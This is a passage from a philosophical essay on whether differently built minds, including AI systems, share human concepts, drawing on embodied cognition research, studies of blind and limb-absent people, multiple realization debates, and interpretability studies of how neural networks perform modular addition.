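Mahon and Caramazza (2008), in *A critical look at the embodied cognition hypothesis and a new proposal for grounding conceptual content*, give the second kind of explanation for the motor findings. They compare motor activity to the salivation of Pavlov's dog. The dog reliably salivates when it recognizes the bell, but it does not recognize the bell by salivating. Likewise, a person who reads *kick* may activate an amodal concept, from which activity then spreads to the leg area through well-used connections. The activity could spread within a fraction of a second, so the early response to *telephone*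 does not rule this explanation out. The stimulation experiment does not rule it out either, because disturbing one system can affect a second, connected system even if the first is not part of the second.

Mahon and Caramazza think that sensory and motor activity enriches a concept on a particular occasion. Without that activity, a person would have a more isolated and impoverished understanding but would still have the concept. They point to people with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement that usually follows brain damage. Some of these people can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name one and explain what it is for.

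### Weiskopf's conditions

The dispute is about which brain activity counts as the concept and which is only a cause or an effect of it. In *Concept empiricism and the vehicles of thought*, Weiskopf sets out conditions for answering this. He begins, as a functionalist would, with the causal role of a concept. A researcher has to specify that role and then find out what in the brain plays it. Weiskopf thinks the most important parts of the role are *categorization*, or grouping things under a common heading, and *inference*, which here means concluding from a thing's category that it has other properties.

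A modal theory must also distinguish seeing a dog from thinking about one, since both would involve the same visual areas. Prinz therefore adds a requirement of *endogenous control*. A perceptual representation is a concept only if something inside the thinker can activate it, as when someone thinks about a dog with none in view.

Weiskopf argues that other brain states meet all these conditions just as well. His main example is the *convergence zone*, proposed by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. A convergence zone is a group of neurons that receives signals from sensory areas, becomes sensitive to a pattern in them, and can later reinstate that pattern. It takes part in recognizing things and drawing conclusions about them, and other parts of the brain can activate it. It may also record which features belong together, which the sensory areas can't do alone. Suppose that a person's brain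 represents red, round, blue and square at the same time. She could be thinking of a red circle and a blue square, or of a blue circle and a red square, and the convergence zone would determine which. Weiskopf calls this last suggestion highly conjectural.

Prinz replies that convergence zones only trigger the real thinking. Weiskopf thinks this assumes the point at issue, because a mechanism for retrieving memories of dogs may itself contain something that stands for dogs. He cites an experiment by Freedman and colleagues (2001), who trained monkeys to distinguish cats from dogs in computer-generated images, many of them blends of the two. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded to all the dogs and others to all the cats. When a monkey learned to sort the same kind of image into three new categories, the neurons began to respond to those instead. The neurons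 therefore do not seem to hold a copy of what the visual areas hold.

A modal theorist could try to exclude the prefrontal cortex with two further conditions, which Weiskopf adapts from David Chalmers's work on the neural basis of consciousness. *Minimality* requires the smallest system whose activity is sufficient for the thought, and *content match* requires that activity to represent the same thing as the thought. The sensory areas would meet both conditions if they alone represented dogs. But when someone wonders whether dogs have spleens and recalls a diagram from a veterinary textbook, her visual areas are probably not the only part of the system that represents dogs. The process that searched for the diagram probably does too, since otherwise it might have retrieved a picture of another animal, so neither condition favours the visual areas.

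Weiskopf concludes that the brain evidence does not support the strongest modal claim, that all thoughts consist entirely of perceptual representations. He distinguishes this from three weaker claims: that all thoughts are partly perceptual, that some are entirely so, and that some are partly so. He thinks the "partly" versions are the most promising. His reasoning also poses a problem for Mahon and Caramazza. If the conditions cannot identify the sensory areas as the concept, they cannot identify an amodal area as the concept either, at least without some further reason to exclude the other areas.

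### Abstract concepts

Abstract concepts are the most likely exceptions to the claim that all thoughts are partly perceptual. Most of the experiments above used words for things that people can see, hear or do, and it is less clear what someone would simulate to think about an odd number. Borghi and Binkofski (2014) distinguish how general a concept is from whether people can perceive the things it covers. *Mammal* is more general than *dog*, but people can see and touch mammals. *Odd number* is harder for a modal theory to explain because nobody can perceive an odd number.

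General concepts are also difficult to explain this way, because one concept can cover things that look as different as a shrew and a whale. Some of the best evidence on how the brain handles such concepts comes from semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the temporal lobes at the sides of the brain, and with them a person's knowledge of ordinary things. One patient had trouble naming pictures of an eagle and an ostrich, but not a chicken, a duck or a swan. As the disease progressed, the patient became unable to name more and more species, but could still identify most of them as birds or animals. People with this disease usually lose what they know about a thing across all the senses together. Many researchers therefore believe that the front of the temporal lobes acts as an amodal hub connected to the sensory and motor areas.

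Defenders of modal theories reply that abstract concepts may draw on experiences of using language, as well as on the emotions and mental operations that Barsalou includes. A growing number of researchers accept some mixture of modal and amodal representation, and Weiskopf's argument supports roughly the same view.

### What would tell the two readings apart?

If motor processing is part of the concept *throw*, someone who lacks that processing should be unable to do some of the things the concept makes possible. She might be unable to tell throwing from pushing, or to infer that a thrown ball leaves the hand. If the concept only triggers motor activity, she should be able to do all of this normally. Either explanation can account for slightly slower performance, so the informative cases are those in which the processing is missing altogether.

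Some of these cases come from damage to the adult brain, and the results are mixed. People with Parkinson's disease or motor neuron disease, both of which impair movement, can have more trouble with action words than with other words, and damage to auditory areas can impair what people know about things that make sounds. Binder and Desai (2011) concluded from a review of such studies that the conceptual problems of people with sensory or motor impairments tend to be subtle, if they occur at all. Semantic dementia, which begins outside the sensory and motor areas, severely impairs conceptual knowledge. This pattern favours Mahon and Caramazza's view. However, patients who once moved normally may have acquired their concepts with the help of movement, and brain diseases rarely affect only one system. People who have never had the relevant experience provide a cleaner test.

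### People born without hands

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, studied people born with no arms or with severely shortened ones. These people had never grasped or thrown anything in the ordinary way, so they had no motor programs for doing so. Eight experiments tested how well they could recognize, anticipate, interpret and remember other people's arm and hand actions. Individual results varied somewhat, but as a group they did this as efficiently as people with typical limbs.

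People who watch a moving arm tend to see it slightly ahead of its real position, except when that would put the arm in an awkward posture. Researchers had taken this as strong evidence that observers simulate the movement with their own motor system, since the error seems to depend on what a human arm can comfortably do. But the participants without typical arms showed the same pattern of errors. This result counts against the claim that motor simulation is part of the concept. Because shared errors are among the best clues to shared processing, it also suggests that a very different body need not lead to different processing.

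An embodied theorist can reply that people born without hands often use their feet for what others do with their hands, and may simulate a throw with a leg. If so, the motor content differs between people while their ability to understand a throw stays the same, so it is hard to see why that particular motor content should determine which concept they have.

### Left-handers and right-handers

Handedness is a much smaller bodily difference, but it affects how the brain responds to action verbs. Willems, Hagoort and Casasanto (2010), in *Body-specific representations of action verbs*, scanned left-handers and right-handers while they read verbs for actions usually done with the dominant hand, such as *throw*. Each half of the brain mainly controls the opposite side of the body. Right-handers showed more activity in the left premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, and left-handers showed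 more in the right.

The strictest version of the claim that processing individuates concepts therefore implies that left-handers and right-handers have different concepts of throwing. This is hard to accept, because the two groups agree about which events are throws and draw the same conclusions from them, and a left-handed coach can teach a right-handed child without either noticing a misunderstanding. A more moderate embodied theorist could say that the two groups' concepts are similar enough, as Barsalou does about small differences in colour vision.

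Casasanto (2009) found that handedness also affects how people think about abstract ideas such as goodness. In one task, people drew an animal that a cartoon character liked in one of two side-by-side boxes and an animal he disliked in the other. Right-handers tended to put the animal he liked on the right, and left-handers tended to put it on the left. English idioms can't explain the left-handers' choices, because those idioms associate only the right with what is good (as in "my right-hand man").

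Casasanto and Chrysikou (2011) then showed that the association changes easily. Right-handers who had lost the use of the right hand after a stroke tended to associate good things with the left. So did healthy right-handers after a few minutes of doing a manual task with the right hand encumbered. If the association were part of the concept *good*, these people would have exchanged one concept of goodness for another, some of them within minutes. It makes more sense to say that their conception changed a little, since they could have explained throughout, in the same words, why honesty is good.

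### Blind and sighted people

Blindness changes a person's experience far more than handedness does. People blind from birth have never seen an elephant, a glance or the colour red, so if concepts are built from perception, their concepts of all three should differ substantially from those of sighted people.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people who had been blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour, which sighted people found the easiest to describe. This counts against the idea that blind people learn such facts by remembering what sighted people tell them, because they should then have done best on whatever is easiest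 to put into words. The pattern of disagreements suggested that blind people often work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

Blind and sighted people were even more alike in their judgments of verbs. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The two groups' judgments were indistinguishable for verbs of seeing and of giving off light. Both groups distinguished a long, intense look (*stare*) from a brief one (*peek*), and a steady light from a flashing one. They differed on verbs of touch and sound, where blind people agreed with one another more than sighted people did.

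Colour is the hardest case because only sight detects it. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, distinguished between knowing the colours of things and understanding how colour works. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. Yet both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour, but not two cars. They also gave similar explanations, and made similar predictions about kinds of object that the researchers had invented. So a blind person may be unsure what colour a stop sign is but still understand why all stop signs have to be the same colour.

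Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of colors in the blind, color-blind, and normally sighted*, asked people to judge how similar pairs of colours were and used the answers to draw a map on which similar colours were close together. For people with ordinary vision, the map was roughly a circle that ran from red through yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. When people with red-green colour blindness judged colour samples, the circle was distorted, with reds and greens too close together, but when they judged colour names, the map was much closer to the usual circle. Blind people, who could use only the names, reproduced some of the arrangement but varied more from person to person.

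The colour-blind participants are a problem for the view that processing profiles individuate concepts. They have one profile for the word *red* and another for a red sample, so the view seems to imply that each of them has two concepts of red, like the patient who does not know that *hives* and *urticaria* are the same thing. But they know that the word applies to the sample, and when what they see conflicts with other people's descriptions, they tend to trust the descriptions. By Machery's test they each have a single concept, because one piece of information overrides the other.

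### Different concepts or different conceptions?

Most of these differences look like differences in conception. A blind man who thinks that hippos are brown has a false belief about hippos, just as the man in Burge's example had one about arthritis. His errors are not unusual in kind, since sighted people's typicality ratings also differ a good deal from one another. The verbs *peek* and *stare* show hardly any difference even in conception.

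It is less clear whether blind and sighted people share the concept *red*. A blind person can refer to red, reason about it and combine the concept with others, but cannot recognize red things by looking at them. If categorization is central to a concept's role, as Weiskopf supposes, then part of the role seems to be missing, though she can still identify red things by asking a friend or using a phone app that names colours. Whether that is enough depends on whether the role requires sorting red things *by sight*. Some philosophers would say that sighted people have an additional concept, of what red looks like, which only someone who has seen red can have. On that view, blind and sighted people still share the ordinary concept they use when they talk to each other about stop signs.

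Brain imaging supports a similar division. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain*, compared how blind and sighted people represent the colours of familiar things. Some brain areas represented this knowledge only in sighted people, but one area in the left temporal lobe represented it in both groups. An embodied theorist can take the extra activity in sighted people as evidence that their concepts have a component that blind people's lack. Someone who identifies the concept with what the two groups share will regard that activity as an addition to the concept. The scans are compatible with both descriptions because the disagreement is about what counts as part of a concept, not about what happens in the brain.

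The experiments do show that neither hands nor sight are necessary for most of what people do with the concepts of actions, animals and looking. Even the concept *red* keeps much of its inferential role in blind people. But each of these groups lacks only one limb function or one sense. Blind people still have touch, hearing and a body that moves through the same surroundings as everyone else's, and people born without hands can see. All of them have human brains and learned a language from people who had the missing experience. A modal theorist can therefore say that any one sense is dispensable as long as others can make up for it, and no experiment on people can test what would happen if all the senses were missing.

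## How different can the processing be before the concept is different?

People born without hands can recognize a throw, and blind people can tell peeking from staring, so some differences in processing seem to leave a concept unchanged. Anyone making the general argument that differently built minds have different concepts therefore needs a way to tell which differences in processing matter. Philosophers have looked for one in the debate about multiple realization, which concerns when two mechanisms count as different ways of doing the same thing.

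### Shapiro's corkscrews

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes how Shapiro took up this problem in 2000 by comparing two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. Both metals are rigid enough to pull out a cork, so the choice of metal matters no more to how the corkscrew works than its colour does. Shapiro therefore counts the two as a single realization. A second realization would have to differ in some property that matters to removing corks. An example might be a hollow needle that pumps air into the bottle until the cork pops out.

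But the needle and the screw work on different principles, so little of what an engineer learns about one will be true of the other. Shapiro calls the generalizations that cover such cases "numbingly dull": all mousetraps can catch mice, and both human eyes and the compound eyes of insects let their owners see. This is a dilemma for anyone who believes in multiple realization. Two mechanisms that differ only in irrelevant ways are the same realization, but two that differ in relevant ways may be different kinds of thing with the same name.

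Suppose that the doctor and a computer program both sort photographs of rashes into hives and other conditions, and always agree. If they go through the same steps, the difference between neurons and silicon is like that between steel and aluminium, and gives us no reason to say that their concepts differ. If they go through different steps, they may have nothing in common except that they pick out hives, and a psychologist who says they have the same concept has explained very little. This is a serious reason to use processing to decide whether two concepts are the same, and it does not depend on any theory of embodiment.

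Generalizations about thinkers are often informative, however. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described an American pedestrian who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit. The prediction works however the pedestrian learned the number, and whatever neural events and muscle movements produce the dialling. It would also work for a program that makes emergency calls. Two systems with different internal steps can therefore have something substantial in common, because what they know and want predicts what they will do.

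Two mechanisms can also differ in relevant ways and still produce exactly the same result. The philosopher Ken Aizawa calls these *compensatory differences*. For instance, a child of 30 kilograms who sits two metres from the middle of a seesaw exerts the same turning force as a child of 20 kilograms who sits three metres away. The children differ in weight and distance, which both affect the force, but the differences cancel out. Similarly, a program might examine fewer features of a rash than the doctor but measure each one more precisely.

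Such cases may be common. As Rosenberg argues in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001), natural selection favours structures for their effects, so it cannot favour one structure over another that has the same effects. Most organisms have genes made of DNA, some viruses have genes made of RNA, and the proteins that cause mad cow disease pass on their shape without either. Training a neural network is similar because it mostly rewards the right output, however the network produces it. We should therefore expect some networks to reach the same answers as people through different processing.

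### Doing the same thing differently

Shapiro later worked out stricter criteria with the philosopher Thomas Polger. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, they amount to four conditions that two systems have to meet to be different realizations of one kind:

1. A higher-level science, such as psychology, puts the systems in the same category.
2. A lower-level science, such as neuroscience, puts them in different categories.
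3. The features that separate them in the lower-level science are among those that put them together in the higher-level one.
4. The lower-level differences are greater than the individual differences that the higher-level science already recognizes between them.

Camera eyes and compound eyes qualify. They have very different structures, and each structure is what enables that kind of eye to see.

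In a famous experiment, researchers rerouted the nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but they were worse than ordinary ferrets at telling visual patterns apart. Polger and Shapiro do not count this as another way of having the same vision, because the unusual wiring helps explain why the ferrets' vision was worse. They say much the same about people whose eyes contain slightly different light-sensitive pigments, since those people also see colours slightly differently.

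By these criteria, the doctor and her patient are more like the two groups of ferrets than like the two kinds of eye. Their methods differ, but the doctor is also faster and presumably more accurate. A program that used a different method but gave the same answers as the doctor, including her mistakes, would be a better candidate for multiple realization. Matching answers would not be enough, though, because Polger and Shapiro do not accept that systems with the same behaviour must have the same underlying psychological function.

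The criteria can be applied only after someone has decided what the function is. If the task is to put index cards in alphabetical order, then inserting cards one at a time and merging sorted piles are two ways of doing it. If the task is to order 1,000 cards with at most 10,000 comparisons, normally only merging will work. Polger and Shapiro leave such decisions to the relevant sciences. Danny Booth objects that many scientists regard the classification of mental states as a philosophical question and leave it to philosophers. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that philosophers often describe mental states more coarsely than brain states, which makes very different brains appear to share a mental state.

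In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) reject the common argument that if thinking is computation, and any computation can run on many kinds of hardware, then a suitable machine could share any human concept. According to them, the argument confuses two meanings of "abstract". A Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, is abstract because it is a mathematical object. A description is abstract in a different sense if it leaves out detail. For example, a physicist can calculate how fast a ball will roll down a slope without mentioning what the ball is made of, but this does not show that a ball of any material would roll. A computational description of a brain may likewise leave out chemistry on which the computation depends. Machines might still share human concepts, but someone would have to check whether their parts can carry out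 the necessary computation.

### Ada, Adder and Odder

Clark keeps a mental process the same and changes the body that carries it out. His first character, Ada, is an accountant who is very good with long tables of figures. She scans the columns, copies some of the numbers onto a pad, and looks back and forth between the pad and the columns. She writes down each intermediate result and looks at it again only when she needs it, so her brain never has to hold the whole problem at once. Clark compares this to a computer moving data in and out of its central registers.

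Some evidence suggests that people work like this. Ballard and colleagues (1997) asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. People often looked at the pattern both before and after picking up a block, as if to check the colour first and the position later. When the researchers changed a block's colour while someone was looking elsewhere, the person usually didn't notice. Ballard and colleagues concluded that people keep very little of the pattern in memory and use eye movements to fetch each piece of information when they need it.

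Clark's second character, Adder, is a snake-like creature that lies on a large touch screen. Each wriggle makes a symbol appear elsewhere on the screen, and Adder reads the symbols by touch, perhaps in a kind of Braille. Adder follows the same procedure as Ada and stores the same intermediate results outside its body. The third character, Odder, does internally some of the steps that Ada and Adder do using the outside world.

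Clark counts all three as computationally equivalent, at least as accountants, because they carry out the same algorithm. On his view, which he calls *extended functionalism*, the causal role that defines a mental process can belong to a whole system of brain, body and surroundings. Whether a step happens in a head or on a pad matters no more than which part of the brain performs it.

The example is a reply to Shapiro, who argues that the body is part of many mental processes. People move their heads to judge how far away things are, for instance, because nearby objects seem to shift more than distant ones. Shapiro regards these movements as part of seeing, and infers that a creature with a nonhuman body would have a nonhuman visual psychology. Clark accepts that bodily movements can be important parts of a process, but denies that two creatures therefore need the same body and movements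 to be in the same mental state. Ada's hand is part of how she does accounts, but Adder carries out the same procedure without hands.

Clark's example is a good reply to the premise that different bodies mean different processing, though he simply stipulates that the three creatures use one algorithm. He also has to ignore some differences in their processing. For example, Adder might read more slowly than Ada, and Odder might forget a figure that Ada would misread from her own handwriting.

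The reply does little to challenge the other main premise, that processing individuates concepts. Clark groups the three accountants by their algorithm, so a fourth who reached the same totals by different steps would not belong to the group. The example therefore doesn't show whether two thinkers who calculate differently, such as a person and a neural network, could share a concept.

### Where the body may be essential

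Clark thinks that the body, or at least a readiness to act, is essential to some experiences of space. He asks us to imagine creatures that see the world upside down but reach, climb and plan climbs perfectly, and are never surprised when their actions succeed. He doubts that we really can, because seeing something as above us seems to involve being ready to look or reach upwards. Similarly, Pete Mandik argues that nobody can hear a sound as coming from a particular direction without having any idea how to turn or point towards it. Rick Grush claims that someone who hears a siren as pulsating must be able to do something in time with it, such as nod or tap a finger.

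A disposition to act is what matters in these cases, so a temporarily paralysed person can still hear where a sound comes from. Clark also sees no reason to think that the disposition requires a human body. Adder could turn towards a siren just as Ada could.

Alva Noë goes further and argues that a creature needs eyes and a body like people's to see as they do. He and Kevin O'Regan point out that the image of a long horizontal line runs straight across the curved retina when someone looks directly at the line, and bends when she looks above it. They hold that seeing the line as straight consists partly in an implicit grasp of such changes, some of which depend on the shape of the eye. Clark replies that later processing could compensate for a differently shaped eye, so two creatures with different eyes might have the same experience.

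Even Clark's spatial cases concern experiences more than concepts. He notes that someone who could not nod or tap in time with a siren might still know by other means that it was pulsating. She would then have the concept *pulsating* without being able to hear the pulse. Similarly, a language model that can't turn towards anything may lack the experience of hearing a sound on the left, but that doesn't mean it lacks the concept *left*.

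Clark uses *body-centrism* for the view that human thought depends on specific details of the human body. The philosopher Pierre Jacob distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of this view. People who hold the weak reading accept that the body contributes to thought by playing a functional role, and that a computational theory can explain what concepts represent and how people process them, while those who hold the strong reading do not. According to Jacob, applying the weak reading to concepts leads to a modal theory of them. Brain studies would support it only when combined with an argument that the rest of the body is part of the mind and not just a tool that the brain uses.

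The weak reading does little to help someone who denies that machines have human concepts, because a machine might play the same functional role with different equipment. The strong reading would help more, but Jacob considers it more controversial.

### When the standard is too fine

Critics of Clark have proposed finer standards than his. People who hear a list of words tend to remember the last few best, while a notebook preserves every entry equally well, so some critics deny that a notebook could be part of a person's memory. Clark answers that a Martian whose memory lacked this quirk would still have a memory, and he deals with other quirks of human memory in the same way. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, objects that this method relies on an undefended assumption about what mental kinds are like. The method shows at most that no single feature is indispensable.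 A cook can leave carrots, celery or barley out of a soup and still make the same soup, but perhaps not if she leaves out all three.

Which features count depends partly on the kind of functionalism. According to Wadham, common-sense functionalists take the causal role of a mental state from what ordinary people implicitly know about minds, while empirical functionalists take it from science. The common-sense role of the concept *hives* might include calling welts "hives" and expecting them to itch. A psychologist might add how long people take to recognize the condition and what they confuse it with. But once response times count, it is hard to say why a difference of 50 milliseconds should matter if a difference of five does not.

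A standard fine enough to give any two people different concepts would also give one person different concepts at different times. Brain imaging studies sometimes find that different people use different brain areas for the same task, and that the same person uses different areas on different occasions. As a student, the doctor may have checked each rash against a list of features, but now she recognizes hives at a glance. By the finest standard, she replaced one concept with another rather than getting better at recognizing hives. She also could not correct her old mistakes about hives, since her earlier beliefs would have involved a different concept.

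The philosopher David Lewis suggested a way to limit such divisions for pain. He thought pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 3 the next. We could similarly distinguish *hives* in humans from *hives* in machines. This would let people share concepts, but it would make it true by definition that people and machines have different ones.

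A better reply is that sharing a concept is a matter of degree. People's concepts could then be very similar without being identical, as Barsalou says of *yellow*, although Fodor would object that similarity presupposes some identity. But the general argument would then show only that AI systems' concepts resemble human ones less as their processing becomes less humanlike, not that AI systems lack human concepts. Someone would have to measure the resemblance and compare it with the variation among people.

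Any such measurement would require choosing how much weight to give each difference. A program that recognizes hives almost instantly may be closer to the doctor in speed than her patient is, but make mistakes that neither of them would make. Whether the program or the patient is more like the doctor overall depends on how much speed and mistakes each count.

### Functions that need particular materials

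A corkscrew's material matters little because a corkscrew has only one simple job. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that the more complicated a part's functions are, the fewer materials can perform them all. Neurons do more than send electrical pulses. They also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through brain tissue, and to ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy. Other brain cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they can directly control a startle response. A chip that reproduced only a neuron's pulses would leave out these chemical responses and the effects of astrocytes.

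Even a property with no function may be hard to change. A brain's colour plays no part in thought, but Cao doubts that any collection of green materials could do everything the brain's actual materials do. A green brain may therefore be physically impossible, even though a green corkscrew is easy to make. Simulating the brain's chemistry on a computer might not help, because many mental functions depend on timing, and calculating how two proteins interact for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

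This means that material can matter even in a functionalist theory, since the role that defines a concept may be so detailed that only something very like a neuron could play it. How detailed the role has to be is again the problem of grain. Cao's doubts apply mainly to the whole range of mental states in a normal human life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about other realizations of a specific ability under restricted conditions, since fewer properties matter. Sorting photographs of rashes is one such ability. Having the concept *hives* requires more, including the ability to use it in new thoughts, but still much less than reproducing everything a brain does.

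The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), makes a related argument about subjective experience, or what it feels like to be a creature. In living cells, thermal motion constantly jostles the molecules, and the cell works by biasing these random movements. Living systems are also continually altered by their own activity, whereas engineers design computers to avoid unplanned changes. Godfrey-Smith concludes that a conventional computer could share only the coarse-grained functions of a human mind, and that we have no reason to think its experience, if it had any, would be like ours.

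Godfrey-Smith's conclusion conflicts with a thought experiment by David Chalmers, in which surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with silicon parts while her behaviour stays the same. Chalmers thinks it implausible that her experience would fade unnoticed. Godfrey-Smith denies that her behaviour could stay exactly the same. For example, her timing would change, and so would the small variations in how she repeats an action.

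Godfrey-Smith accepts that an artificial system can genuinely perceive, learn, remember and infer in a coarse-grained sense, so his argument does not show that machines lack human concepts. To extend his conclusion to concepts, someone would have to show that having a concept depends on the fine-grained activity of living cells.

Godfrey-Smith's claims about experience are also disputed. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that the nature of metabolism does not support them. *Minds, machines, and molecules* (2020) accepts that fine-grained functions matter, but points to computers that use the random motion of molecules and so might meet Godfrey-Smith's criteria. If so, his argument counts more against conventional chips than against machines in general.

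### Five standards for sharing a concept

The table applies five standards to the doctor and the program that sort the same photographs in the same way. The last column applies them to the doctor and her patient, because a standard by which two ordinary people have different concepts can't show that a machine is unusual.

| What has to match | Do the doctor and the program share the concept? | Do the doctor and the patient? |
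|---|---|---|
| **Reference:** what the concept picks out | Probably, unless the program responds to something that merely accompanies hives in these photographs | Yes |
| **Inferential role:** the conclusions that lead to and from the concept | No, if the program only produces a label; perhaps, if it can also reason about causes and treatment | Largely |
| **Algorithm:** the steps | Their matching answers do not settle this | Probably not, since one recognizes hives at a glance and the other compares photographs |
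| **Representational format:** for example, re-created sensations or arbitrary symbols | Not fully, if the human concept includes traces of touch or itching | Largely, since they have similar senses |
| **Physical mechanism:** the materials and physical processes | No | Yes in broad terms, but not in detail |

The general argument needs a standard that people usually meet and AI systems do not. Requiring the same algorithm is a poor choice, because the doctor and the patient may fail that test while the program passes it. If we describe physical mechanism broadly enough to cover all human brains, it separates people from conventional computers, but we would still need a reason to think that this difference affects which concept a thinker has. Representational format is more promising, at least for concepts closely tied to the senses. But it might also separate blind from sighted people for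 *red*, and it would not exclude a machine with sufficiently humanlike senses.

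## Do people and neural networks that add in different ways share the concept of addition?

Addition is a good test case for these standards because researchers have traced many of the steps some neural networks take to add, and most people know several ways of doing it.

People add in different ways depending on the numbers. To add 29 + 2, someone will probably count on from 29, but she remembers the answer to 4 + 5. For 36 + 59, she may add 60 and take away 1. For 3,487 + 2,965, she may use the written method she learned at school, lining up the digits and working from the right. Since 7 + 5 is 12, she writes 2 and carries 1 into the next column. Young children often count on their fingers, and remember more of the answers as they get older.

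These methods have different processing profiles. Counting on takes longer for 29 + 8 than for 29 + 2, and a slip usually makes the answer wrong by one. Forgetting to carry makes it wrong by ten or a hundred. Yet a person treats the methods as ways to find the same sum, and uses one to check another. If a processing profile determined which concept she was using, she would have several concepts of addition and might switch between them while adding up a single shopping bill.

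### Clocks and pizzas

The networks that researchers understand best do a simpler kind of addition, the kind people do with hours. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this *modular addition*. It means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number (here 12) and keeping the remainder. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 in place of 12, then examined how the networks reached their answers.

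The networks had arranged the numbers around circles. With 12 numbers, each step around the circle is 30 degrees, so 3 is at 90 degrees and 10 is at 300. A network can store each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, which are (0, 1) for 3 and (0.5, −0.87) for 10. Following earlier work by Neel Nanda and others, Zhong and colleagues concluded that some networks add the two angles, like someone turning the hand of a clock. This requires multiplying coordinates:

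cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 10 and 3, the first line gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1.

Other networks seemed to use a method that Zhong and colleagues named the pizza. It finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which doesn't require multiplying them. The midpoint of 3 and 10 is (0.25, 0.07), inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. Other pairs that add up to 1, such as 5 and 8 or 6 and 7, have midpoints on the same straight line through the centre. These lines divide the circle into slices, and the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on.

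The pizza method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, reduces the problem. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of its answers right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got them all right. In a pizza network, but not a clock network, the score for the correct answer also depended on how far apart the two numbers were, so the scores showed which method a network was using.

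### One algorithm or two?

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace one large remainder problem with several small ones. To find 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, for example, we can divide by 3 and by 4 instead of by 12. Dividing 10 and 3 by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Dividing them by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and dividing 5 by 4 leaves 1. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases is 1, so 10 + 3 comes to 1 on the clock.

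The number 59 cannot be split up this way because it is prime. The networks do something similar but approximate. Each group of neurons adds support to a set of candidate answers, and the correct answer gets the most support overall. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones, with one to four layers. They compare the algorithm to a template that programmers can fill in differently, such as a search procedure that can store its waiting list in different formats.

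Later work made the networks seem even more alike. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of neurons at once, including those in networks that Zhong and colleagues had made public. They found that the supposed clock network contained the same disc of midpoints as the pizza network, and concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally in such networks.

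This history shows why individuating concepts by algorithm is risky. Two networks that appeared to add differently in 2023 turned out to share an algorithm when described more abstractly, and to have much the same internal geometry when examined more closely. A claim that two systems use different algorithms must specify a level of description, and even then it can be wrong.

The small networks do not have the concept of addition, on the definition used here, because they answer only one type of question and cannot combine addition with anything else.

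### Inside language models

Language models are better candidates, since they can use addition in many contexts. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three mid-sized models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The models got between 77% and 98% right. Each model represents a number by its position on a line and on several circles at once. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, gives the example of 17. This number is at position 1 on a circle with 2 positions, 2 on a circle with 5, 7 on a circle with 10 and 17 on a circle with 100. The smaller circles specify the number's last digit and whether it is odd, and the largest indicates its approximate size.

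To check that the models use these circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced part of a model's activity with an artificial version built only from the line and the circles. The replacement preserved most of the information the model needed to add. Removing the line and circles hurt the model's addition about as much as removing everything it represented about the number. They believe the models add by the clock method. In GPT-J they could see the circles for the answer form in the middle layers, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication that a clock requires, so their evidence is stronger on what the model computes at that stage than on how.

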